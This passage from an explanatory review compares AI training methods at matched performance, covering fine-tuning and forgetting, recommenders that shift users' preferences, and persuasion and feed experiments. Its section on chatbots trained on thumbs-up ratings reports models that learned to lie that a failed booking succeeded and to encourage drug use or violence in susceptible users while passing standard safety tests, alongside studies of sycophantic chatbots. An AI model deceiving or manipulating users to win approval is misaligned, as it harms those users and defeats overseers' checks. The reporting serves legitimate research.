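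*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, by Nirmit Joshi, Nathan Srebro and Eran Malach, disputes that conclusion. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on tool use with two supervised settings. The first used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 64, and the second used $10^{-5}$ and 16. The second scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but kept 9.27 points more of the model's average score on older benchmarks.

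Both settings use supervised fine-tuning on the same examples. An engineer who looked only at the tool-use score would have picked the first, which scored one question higher but caused more forgetting.

Joshi and colleagues then repeated four of the comparisons in *Retaining by Doing*. The table gives each model's gain on the new task, followed by its average loss on other tasks, in percentage points.

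| Model and new task | Supervised, original settings | Supervised, lower rate and batch size | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 9.3, 33.0 | 12.1, −0.6 | 12.0, 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | 22.6, 25.9 | 18.2, 1.6 | 21.4, 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 4.3, 24.0 | 6.2, 2.7 | 8.7, 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | 26.3, 20.8 | 24.6, 3.9 | 21.6, 0.3 |

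In the first row, supervised fine-tuning matched the gain from reinforcement learning and slightly improved the other abilities. Under the original settings, it had looked far worse on both measures.

The other rows are less favorable to supervised fine-tuning. On instructions with the 8B model, reinforcement learning gained more while losing about the same amount. On general knowledge with the 1B model, it gained more and lost less. In the last row, supervised fine-tuning gained three points more but also lost 3.6 points more, so neither method is clearly better. The table also reports only one reinforcement learning setting per task, and tuning might have improved those results too.

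The appendix of *Retaining by Doing* gives a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ for the 8B model, but according to Joshi and colleagues, the released training script uses a rate ten times as high. With the script's rate, they obtained results close to the published ones, including a loss of 33.0 points on the general-knowledge task, where the published loss was 38.5. The published forgetting therefore probably came from the higher rate.

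### Two rules for choosing settings

Joshi and colleagues propose that engineers choose settings by both gain and retention. Let $\Delta_L$ be the change in accuracy on the new task and $\Delta_R$ the change in average accuracy on older ones, so that $\Delta_R$ is negative when a model forgets. The first rule picks the settings $\lambda$ with the largest sum:

$$\lambda^\star=\arg\max_\lambda\big[\Delta_L(\lambda)+\Delta_R(\lambda)\big].$$

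In the tool-use experiment, the higher learning rate gained 26.1 points and lost 10.7, for a net gain of 15.4. The lower rate gained 25.1 and lost 1.4, for a net gain of 23.7, so the lower rate is better under the rule.

The second rule sets a limit $\epsilon$ on forgetting and picks the largest gain within it:

$$\lambda^\star_\epsilon=\arg\max_\lambda\Delta_L(\lambda)\quad\text{subject to}\quad-\Delta_R(\lambda)\le\epsilon.$$

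The first rule gives a point gained on the new task the same weight as a point lost in average older ability. A method that gains ten points and loses nine therefore ties with one that gains one and loses none, although few companies would consider them equivalent. The second rule avoids this problem by comparing gains under the same limit on forgetting, much as unlearning with control compared removal at a similar level of retained knowledge.

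Both rules use an average, which can hide large losses. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on bar-exam questions with the supervised settings selected under the first rule, its average score on nine older abilities fell by 9.9 points. Its mathematics score fell by about 19 points and its instruction-following score by about 23, while its general knowledge barely changed.

Most of the forgetting in these experiments was on tests that require a written answer. At the highest learning rate, scores on these tests fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. Some of the drop may not be lost knowledge, because a model may still know an answer but have trouble producing it in the required form.

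Testing nine abilities for every setting takes a lot of compute. Joshi and colleagues found that three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choices as all nine on the two tasks they had held back for this check. They also tried a search that raises the learning rate while forgetting stays below two points and lowers it otherwise. The search tested four settings instead of 21 and found the best one on two of three tasks. On the third, its choice was 2.7 points worse by the first rule.

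They found that neither how much the weights moved during training nor the error on the new task distinguished the runs that forgot heavily from those that did not. They did not report testing whether KL divergence could distinguish them, so their result does not count against the law in *RL's Razor*.

### Which earlier experiments did they repeat?

Joshi and colleagues repeated experiments from two papers. They repeated the general-knowledge and instruction-following experiments from *Retaining by Doing* on the two Llama models, using both GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. They left out that paper's Qwen comparisons, and also its arithmetic puzzles because the released example answers lacked reasoning. The second paper is about self-distillation, a method described below. They used its chemistry and tool-use data with Qwen2.5-7B.

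Joshi and colleagues did not rerun the sweeps in *RL's Razor*, so they have not refuted its frontiers. A failure to try low learning rates can't easily explain those frontiers either. Joshi and colleagues' gentler setting for tool use, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ with a batch size of 16, is within the range that Shenfeld and colleagues swept. But the sweep went no lower than $10^{-5}$, and its main language-model experiments used a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, which an even lower rate might have suited better.

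### Self-distillation against well-tuned supervised training

Reinforcement learning requires a reward, and many tasks come only with example answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose an on-policy method for such tasks. They use the same model in two roles:

1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, sees the question and an example answer.
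3. At each word of the student's answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next word.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

On tool use, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the problems without an example and 100% with one. The model given an example served as the teacher, and its answers had a KL divergence of 0.68 from those of the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning. The teacher therefore answered correctly while staying fairly close to the original model.

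*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this could reduce forgetting. In its model of step-by-step reasoning, a hint changes the teacher's probabilities only at the step where the student went wrong, so training leaves the other steps mostly unchanged.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues reported that self-distillation learned more than supervised fine-tuning and forgot much less. Joshi and colleagues tuned both methods by the first rule and compared them again on two sizes of Qwen2.5. Each entry gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on older tasks.

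| New task and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, 7B | 34.6, 1.4 | 37.0, 3.2 |
| Tool use, 7B | 28.5, 2.8 | 28.5, 2.1 |
| Bar exam, 7B | 23.3, 9.9 | 26.7, 5.4 |
| Chemistry, 14B | 26.5, 1.3 | 29.8, 3.1 |
| Tool use, 14B | 7.6, 1.6 | 6.9, 2.0 |
| Bar exam, 14B | 19.9, 5.3 | 24.6, 3.0 |

The gains match exactly only for tool use at 7B, where self-distillation lost 0.7 points less. With three seeds and standard deviations of about 0.4, that is weak evidence of a difference. In chemistry, self-distillation learned more and forgot more at both sizes. On the bar exam, it learned more and forgot less at both sizes, so careful tuning did not remove its advantage there.

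The second rule gives similar results. When forgetting was limited to three points, the 7B models gained about the same from both methods in chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and supervised fine-tuning only 7.3. With a two-point limit, the gains were 8.6 and 7.3, so testing only the stricter limit would have missed most of the difference.

Joshi and colleagues tested twice as many settings for self-distillation, which probably helped it a little. Self-distillation also takes about 1.9 times as much computing to train, because the student model has to generate answers. But it tolerates a wider range of learning rates before it forgets badly, which helps engineers who cannot run a long search for the right one.

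The original paper also trained a model on three tasks in turn, and with supervised fine-tuning the model lost each skill when training moved on to the next. Joshi and colleagues repeated only the chemistry and tool-use stages, in that order, because the medical data for the third were unavailable. Lowering the learning rate and batch size in the tool-use stage was enough for supervised fine-tuning to preserve the model's chemistry skill about as well as self-distillation did.

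Results with other models are mixed. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival method in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on tool use by self-distillation. The model's average on older benchmarks did not change, but its tool-use score fell from 52.6% to 35.1%, so it kept its earlier abilities without learning the task. With Qwen3-8B-Base, self-distillation scored one point higher than supervised fine-tuning on tool use but 1.7 points lower on the older benchmarks, so it forgot more for nearly the same gain.

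### When the learning rate is not the explanation

A lower learning rate does not always reduce forgetting. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on reasoning problems with supervised fine-tuning. One pass at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ lowered the model's instruction-following score from 64.2% to 54.3%. One pass at $10^{-5}$ instead lowered it to 40.5%, and the model improved less at competition mathematics. A second pass at the lower rate narrowed the gap in mathematics but hardly restored instruction-following.

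*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) links longer initial training to more forgetting later, and treats a low learning rate as only a partial remedy. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that mixing in text like that of the initial training allowed fine-tuning at a high learning rate without much forgetting. A comparison that adds such text for only one method would therefore be unfair, even if both methods used their best learning rates.

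Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning favors the reasoning strategies that worked in training and suppresses others that a different task may need.

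Supervised fine-tuning caused broader forgetting in their experiments, especially in Gemma. Its example answers came from a larger Qwen model and may have suited the smaller Qwen model better than Gemma. The experiments also used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ for supervised fine-tuning and $10^{-6}$ for reinforcement learning. Suitable rates differ between methods, so the fiftyfold difference is not an error in itself. But Joshi and colleagues saw heavy forgetting in Llama 8B at $5\times10^{-5}$, so the learning rate may have caused some of the forgetting here too.

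### More retention despite a larger KL divergence

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, studied how training on science questions changed Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's *circuit* for the task, the set of attention heads (components that pass information between words) that produce the behavior. The original circuit had 297 heads. About 68% of them were still in the circuit after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning.

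The model trained by reinforcement learning also kept more of its earlier abilities, even though its KL divergence from the original model was larger. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that preserving circuits may explain retention better than a small KL divergence does.

This is only indirect evidence against the law in *RL's Razor*, because it uses KL divergence measured on the older tasks, while the law concerns KL divergence on the new task. It is more direct evidence against the older idea that forgetting follows from how much a model's answers change on tasks it already knew.

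The experiment also started reinforcement learning from the model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so it measures the effect of adding a second stage rather than comparing two separate methods. Reinforcement learning adapted more slowly, but the researchers also grouped models by their score on the new task. Circuits were similar at low scores, but at the highest scores reinforcement learning preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit. The experiment covered only one 3B model and one task, so this explanation is promising but not established.

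### Correct answers in a preferred style

The labels in the toy experiment of *RL's Razor* caused extra forgetting even though they were all correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simple model that a teacher's style alone can cause extra forgetting. For example, "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, but supervised training copies the teacher's usual wording, while reinforcement learning rewards every correct wording equally.

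The harm arises because the model outputs its most probable wording. Suppose "yes" is correct and the model gives it a total probability of 52%, split evenly between two wordings at 26% each. "No" has 48%, but a teacher's strong preference for one wording has concentrated 40% there. The model will output that wording and be wrong, even though it gives "yes" a higher total probability.

The theorem assumes that both methods start from a model that makes no mistakes on the old task and has no preference among wordings. It also assumes that the new task's questions differ on average from a neutral center, and that the teacher's style preference is stronger for one answer than for the other. Training follows the exact average update, without the noise of sampling questions. Under these assumptions, there is a limited period during which supervised training makes errors on both tasks and reinforcement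 learning makes none on either.

With longer training in sufficiently small steps, the errors from supervised training shrink towards zero on both tasks, so the theorem establishes a gap at equal training time. Once both methods reach full performance on the new task, they forget the same amount. The gap also vanished in simulations where the teacher did not favor any particular wording, which again suggests that the example answers matter as much as the method. Liang and colleagues studied one-word answers in a model far simpler than a language model, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

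### What would settle the dispute?

The chemistry results conflict most directly. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their supervised sweep on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found that high accuracy in chemistry required substantial forgetting at every size. Joshi and colleagues raised the 7B model's accuracy on the same kind of question from 33.9% to 68.6%, while its score on older tasks fell by 1.4 points. They also struggled to reproduce the amount of forgetting reported in the self-distillation paper, and do not know why.

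Different example answers may be part of the reason. *RL's Razor* used answers from GPT-4o, while Joshi and colleagues used the data released with the self-distillation paper. The two studies also used different sets of older benchmarks, six in one and nine in the other.

A direct test would tune reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on the same model with the same questions and benchmarks, give each the same number of runs, and include learning rates below $10^{-5}$. It would also need example answers from more than one teacher. So far, reinforcement learning has usually caused less forgetting at equal gain, but the tool-use result shows that the same gain does not always come with the same amount of forgetting. A claim that supervised fine-tuning forgets more is hard to interpret without the learning rate, batch size and source of the example answers.

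## Do systems trained on engagement or approval change users more for the same score?

Nobody knows for most systems, because few studies compare systems at the same score. In one simulation, a recommender trained with a penalty for changing its users changed them less than the same kind of recommender trained without it, and also got more engagement. Chatbots trained on simulated users' approval learned to manipulate some of those users, and people rate flattering chatbots higher, but these studies compared systems with different levels of approval.

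### What would users have become anyway?

A starting-state baseline would penalize changes that happen anyway, as it does in the sushi gridworld. For example, a video service penalized for every change in its users' interests would have an incentive to keep a twelve-year-old watching cartoons.

The ideal baseline in Carroll and colleagues' *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* is how users would change if they could see and consider everything on offer. Nobody can observe that, so the paper instead uses the changes that occur under a recommender that picks items at random, which it calls *natural preference shifts*. This baseline is not fully neutral, because random picks from a catalog that is mostly sport will mostly be sport.

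Their method predicts the effects of a new recommender before anyone releases it:

1. Collect records of past sessions, showing which items each user saw and which one the user chose.
2. Train a network to estimate a user's current preferences from that history. Preferences are never visible, so the researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and train the network until its estimates predict the recorded choices.
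3. Simulate the new recommender. It shows a list to a simulated user, the user picks an item, the network updates its estimate of the user's preferences, and the cycle repeats.
4. Do the same with random recommendations, which gives the natural shifts.
5. Measure how far the first set of preferences departs from the second, and penalize the excess when training the recommender.

The excess shift is

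$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t\cdot u_t-x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}}\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user chose at step $t$, $u_t$ is the user's preferences at that point, and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ is what those preferences would have been under random recommendations. The product $x\cdot u$ is the engagement the item produces. If a user gets 0.9 from a video that would otherwise have been worth 0.2 to them, the video adds 0.7 to the excess.

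During training the penalty takes the form of a bonus. The recommender maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[x_t\cdot u_t+\nu_1\,x_t\cdot u_0+\nu_2\,x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}}\big],$$

so it also earns credit for items that users would have liked with their initial preferences, $u_0$, or with their natural ones. The experiments gave all three terms equal weight.

### Engagement and shift in the simulation

The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. All users start near 130 degrees. Users choose more predictably when their preferences are near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender can increase engagement by moving them there.

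A short-horizon recommender maximizes engagement with the next item only. A long-horizon one uses reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole session. The table gives average totals per session, and its last column is the first minus the third.

| Recommender | Engagement | The same items, valued by initial preferences | The same items, valued by natural preferences | Excess shift |
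|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Short-horizon, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement and changed its users the most. All of its score depended on that change, because the items its users chose would have had negative value to them if they had seen a session of random recommendations instead.

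The two unpenalized recommenders had different levels of engagement, so these figures can't show whether planning ahead causes more drift for the same score. Comparing the other recommender with an early checkpoint of the long-horizon one, saved when its engagement was 5.71, would help answer that.

The penalty's effect is clearer for the short-horizon recommender, where engagement rose from 5.71 to 6.20 and the excess shift fell from 3.70 to 3.10. For the long-horizon recommender, the penalty removed over 90% of the excess shift but also reduced engagement by 30%, a loss the paper describes as slight. Nobody trained a long-horizon recommender with a milder penalty to reach an engagement of 6.20. Splitting users between the two long-horizon versions could give that engagement on average, with an average excess shift of about 4.0, but a single recommender trained for that level might produce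 a smaller shift.

The last row shows a flaw in the measure. Users of the penalized long-horizon recommender got a value of 5.28 from items that they would have valued at 6.21 under their initial preferences. The shift measured from initial preferences is therefore negative, which is impossible for a true distance, and a recommender can score well on this measure while its users become harder to please.

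A company would not have access to users' real preferences, so it would have to rely on the learned model of users from step 2. That model ranked the two long-horizon recommenders correctly, but it estimated the excess shift of the unpenalized one at 3.53 when the true figure was 8.58. It also predicted nearly equal engagement for the two, at 5.58 and 5.42, when the true figures were 7.49 and 5.28. An engineer who matched recommenders on predicted engagement would therefore have compared two systems with very different true engagement.

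Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that a system could score higher by changing users, and they note that this isn't true of every real service. Real preferences also depend on people's beliefs about the world, which the simulated users don't have.

### Two later simulations

*Algorithmic Drift* (Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues, 2024) uses a different baseline, an "organic" model in which users choose from the whole catalog with only a rough idea of how well each item suits them. This resembles having no recommender more closely than random recommendations do. Half of the items are labeled harmful and half neutral, and the 2,000 simulated users differ in how much of each they consume.

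One of their measures follows a random walk through the choices that a user made in repeated simulations. If $h$ stands for harmful items and $n$ for neutral ones, the drift score is

$$\Pr(h|h)\Pr(h|n)-\Pr(n|n)\Pr(n|h),$$

where $\Pr(h|n)$ is the chance that a walk starting on a neutral item ends on a harmful one. Suppose walks end on a harmful item 60% of the time when they start on one and 30% of the time when they start on a neutral item. The score is then 0.18 − 0.28, or −0.10, on a scale from −1 (always neutral) to 1 (always harmful).

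Drift was strong when 90% of users had mixed tastes and almost absent when only a third did. The recommender learns from similar users, so people with mixed tastes connect the two extremes. Drift was also stronger when users followed recommendations more readily. The simulation holds that readiness fixed but includes only one recommendation algorithm, so comparing methods would require a second algorithm with the same accuracy, serving the same users.

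Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, compared eight algorithms using records of Amazon purchases and of music listening on Last.fm. They fixed the *adoption rate* (the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently), the length of the list, and the number of items each user consumed per day. Each simulation ran for two years, with monthly retraining.

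In each Last.fm simulation, individual users' listening became less diverse over time, whatever the adoption rate. At the end of the simulations, their listening was more diverse at higher adoption rates, but according to the paper this apparent gain in diversity is illusory.

That conclusion is doubtful as a claim about what recommendations cause. The adoption rates included zero, and a decline that also happens without recommendations can't be attributed to them. The simulated users would tend to repeat themselves anyway, because 40% of the items they considered when choosing independently came from their past favorites. Last.fm users who followed recommendations ended up with more varied listening than those who ignored them, so the recommenders helped on this measure.

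Holding the adoption rate fixed does not equalize performance. On the Amazon data, the share of an algorithm's top ten recommendations that matched real purchases ranged from 5.6% to 15.1% across the eight algorithms. But BPR, which ranks items by patterns in past purchases, and NGCF, a neural network that uses the links between users and items, had similar scores of 11.0% and 11.2%. BPR was among the three algorithms that concentrated purchases most sharply on popular items as adoption rose, and it more than doubled the similarity between users' purchases. NGCF had weaker effects on both, probably because its recommendations covered 39% of the catalog, compared with about 7% for BPR.

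This matched comparison, which the paper doesn't highlight, suggests that two equally accurate recommenders can change their users' behavior by different amounts. The accuracy figures come from real purchases made before the simulation began, so drift had not inflated them. They don't show whether the recommenders remained equally accurate through two years of retraining.

### Chatbots trained on a thumbs-up

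Chatbot companies can train on ratings from their own users, which cost nothing to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the risks of doing this, using simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training, on its own conversations, making highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

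Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users their flight was booked, because admitting the error brought bad ratings. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

In another test, only some of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from hints in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference from the original model.

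The study compares each model before training with its highest-approval checkpoint from training. Approval rose during training, so this is a raw comparison rather than one at equal approval. The researchers saw similar results in early experiments with another training algorithm and argue that the problem comes from the feedback. They did not test whether one algorithm manipulates more than another at the same approval.

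Matching chatbots on average approval would be a poor test because it can hide harm to a small group. Suppose susceptible users are 2% of all users, and they approve of 20% of responsible answers and 90% of harmful ones. Giving them harmful answers instead of responsible ones would raise overall approval by only 1.4 percentage points. Two chatbots could therefore score within two points of each other even if one gave susceptible users responsible answers and the other gave them harmful ones. A useful comparison would match chatbots on approval among the other 98%, whose ratings reflect good advice, and report harm to susceptible users separately.

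The same comparison would help in judging remedies. The researchers had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Mixing in standard safety data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. To show how much a remedy lowers approval, researchers could plot harm against approval from non-susceptible users at each checkpoint, with and without the remedy.

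### Flattery raises approval as well as influence

Experiments with people have compared chatbots that behave differently, but they have not compared training methods. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got a chatbot that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial ones do, and half got one that did not. On a seven-point scale, the first group ended up about one point more convinced that they were in the right, and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

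The two chatbots did not receive equal approval. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, people rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to return to it. Some of its influence may therefore come from being better liked. Because both groups talked to a chatbot, the experiment also can't separate how much flattery raised people's conviction from how much the other chatbot lowered it. A third group that only thought about the conflict would provide a baseline.

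To fix the mismatch, researchers could make the less flattering chatbot more likable in some way that does not itself affect people's judgment of the conflict. This is better than comparing only people who gave the same rating, which misleads for the same reason as selecting training runs with equal scores. Someone who gives a high rating to a chatbot that disagrees with them is probably more open to criticism than someone who gives the same rating to a flattering one.

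In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of written replies separately from their content. A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on participants' conviction or willingness to make amends. If warmth raises ratings, researchers could add it to the less flattering chatbot until both chatbots had equal ratings, then compare their influence.

Systems that earn equal approval on one day may not do so later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials with 3,534 people in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, while signs of attachment grew. Using the chatbot for a month had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social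 health.

Moderate relationship-seeking produced both the most enjoyment and the most attachment. Because enjoyment rises and then falls as the setting increases, people should enjoy some mild setting and some strong one equally. Researchers could compare attachment at those two settings with enjoyment matched, provided that they repeated the match each week.

### Do users approve of being disempowered?

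*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar patterns in ordinary use. An AI system classified 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude by their potential to disempower the user, for example by confirming a delusion or making a moral decision for them. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

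In a separate set of over 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern held across topics, so differences in subject are unlikely to explain it. But these were different conversations with different people, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. A matched comparison would need two kinds of answer to the same requests, shown to randomly chosen users, with both kinds receiving equal approval.

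The ratings also depended on what users had noticed. Approval was above average when the conversation suggested that a user had already adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice or judgment, and these users often expressed regret. So two chatbots with equal approval at the end of a chat might have very different approval a month later. A company that wants to compare them fairly should probably collect ratings at both times.

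Approval can rise without more disempowerment. The researchers also tested a *preference model*, which scores answers during training in place of a human judge. They wrote 360 requests likely to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to pick the best from increasingly large samples. Picking from more answers raises the winner's score, but the share of winners that were disempowering did not change substantially.

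So optimizing harder for the score left the side effect about the same on these requests. But this preference model had been trained to favor honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. Running the same test with a model trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would show whether raw approval is worse. Researchers could choose sample sizes at which the two models' winning answers were equally popular with users, then compare how many in each set were disempowering.

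### When influence is the score

Sometimes a chatbot's task is to change people's minds. A health service may want one that persuades smokers to quit, and a campaign may want one that wins votes. Influence is then the measure of performance, so two chatbots matched on performance have equal influence by definition. Anyone worried about the influence itself needs the raw persuasion figures. A matched comparison can still show which training method causes less harm of other kinds for the same amount of persuasion.

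*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the data for such comparisons. In three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, chatbots tried to persuade participants on political issues. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also used AI, checked against professional fact-checkers, to judge the accuracy of 466,769 claims the chatbots made.

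The researchers trained two Llama models for persuasion using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned from about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the other method, a reward model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind, and the chatbot sent the reply with the largest predicted change. The table gives, in percentage points, the effect of each method and the difference between two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart.

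| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| Reward model picks each reply | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Newer GPT-4o in place of the older | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The first row is nearly a matched comparison. Fine-tuning made no significant difference to how much the chatbots changed people's minds, but the fine-tuned ones made more accurate claims. A campaign would therefore have no reason to choose the less accurate ones.

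The other two rows don't compare systems at equal persuasiveness, since persuasion and accuracy both changed. The reward-model method's strength depends on how many replies it can choose from. Weakening it to match the untrained chatbot would leave it only one reply to choose from, making it identical to that chatbot. A matched comparison therefore requires making the original chatbot more persuasive in some other way, such as by using a larger model. That comparison would probably count against the reward model, because among models with the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

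The loss in accuracy that accompanied each gain in persuasion therefore varied. The newer GPT-4o lost 3.6 points of accuracy for each point of persuasion it gained over the older one, the reward model lost about one, and larger models lost none.

The persuasive chatbots all made many claims. Telling a chatbot to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than any other strategy tested, including storytelling and moral appeals. With this instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

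Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the false claims were a by-product and did not themselves persuade people. Telling one chatbot to make up information raised its inaccurate claims by 2.5 points but did not make it more persuasive. This test was randomized, though the increase was small compared with the difference in accuracy between the two versions of GPT-4o, which was five times as large. The researchers also found no link between persuasion and the number of false claims after adjusting for the total number of claims. This result is weaker evidence, because the training and the instructions both affected how many claims a chatbot made.

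If false claims don't add to persuasion, it should be possible to remove them without making the chatbot less persuasive. The reward-model method makes this easy to check. Of the 12 or more candidate replies, the chatbot could send the most persuasive one that passes a fact-check. Researchers could allow it more candidates until it was as persuasive as the unchecked version, then compare the accuracy of the two versions' claims.

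The result may also depend on whether the comparison uses the number of false claims or their share of all claims. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive conditions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%. But it would make 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, so each conversation would contain between six and seven false claims instead of about one.

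Two chatbots that are equally persuasive on the day can also differ in how much of their effect lasts. About 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Someone who cares about lasting changes of mind would need to match the chatbots on the effect that remains later.

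## What do studies of live platforms hold fixed?

Most studies of live platforms assign users to feeds at random, which makes the groups alike on average but lets performance differ. One group may spend more time on the platform than the other, so the results are mostly total effects. Researchers have rarely, if ever, deliberately set two live feeds to the same engagement and compared their side effects, although engagement happened to be nearly equal in a few comparisons.

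These studies also compare finished feeds rather than training methods, so they can't show whether a difference in training caused a side effect.

### What each design makes equal

In a feed-switching experiment, some users leave the platform's usual feed for another, most often a chronological one, which puts the newest posts first. In a browser experiment, participants install an extension that rearranges the posts before they appear. Other researchers use bots, automated accounts that watch what a real person watched and then follow a fixed rule. Researchers can also collect posts from two feeds and ask the same person to rate them all.

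| Design | What is equal | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Switching feeds at random | Users, on average | Available posts, time spent, engagement |
| Re-ranking in the browser | Users, on average, and sometimes the available posts | Time spent, engagement, use on phones |
| Bots with a real user's history | Past viewing and the rule for choosing videos | The recommended videos |
| Rating posts from two feeds | The user and the number of posts read | How long the user would have stayed on each feed |

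### The 2020 election experiments

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Guess and colleagues, reports experiments on Facebook and Instagram. For three months around the 2020 US election, some consenting users had a chronological feed and others kept the usual algorithm. The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms. The researchers found no significant effect on *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one.

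The chronological feed also changed which posts people saw on Facebook. It had 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reports that hateful and intolerant content fell by almost half, and attributes the rise in untrustworthy content to the loss of an algorithm that demotes sources of repeated misinformation.

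People in the chronological group therefore read less and also read different posts. If reading less reduced polarization and the new mix of posts increased it, the study could have found no overall effect because the two effects canceled out.

In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues changed the mix of posts more directly, cutting those from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. The users saw less uncivil language, but their attitudes showed no detectable change on any of eight measures. This suggests that a moderate change in the mix had little effect on attitudes in those months.

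### Effects per post and per user

The number of political posts a person sees is the number of posts viewed, $N$, multiplied by the political share, $s$. If 0 stands for the usual feed and 1 for the new one, the change in exposure is

$$N_1s_1-N_0s_0=(N_1-N_0)s_0+N_1(s_1-s_0).$$

The first term on the right is the change due to the amount of use, and the second is the change due to the mix.

Suppose a Facebook user views 200 posts a day on the usual feed, and 10% of them are political. On the chronological feed, the political share rises by the 15.2% found in the experiment, from 10% to 11.5%, but the user views only 160 posts. The user then sees about 18.4 political posts a day instead of 20, even though they make up a larger share of the feed. Lower use removes 4 political posts a day, and the new mix adds back only 2.4.

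The same assumed drop of a fifth in posts viewed gives the following results for all three kinds of content.

| Content on Facebook | Change per post viewed | Change per user per day |
|---|---|---|
| Political | +15.2% | −8% |
| Untrustworthy | +68.8% | +35% |
| Hateful or intolerant | Almost −50% | Almost −60% |

For political content, the sign of the effect changes once people view over 13% fewer posts. Studying how a feed affects the public requires figures per user, while an engineer who wants to know what the feed favors needs them per post.

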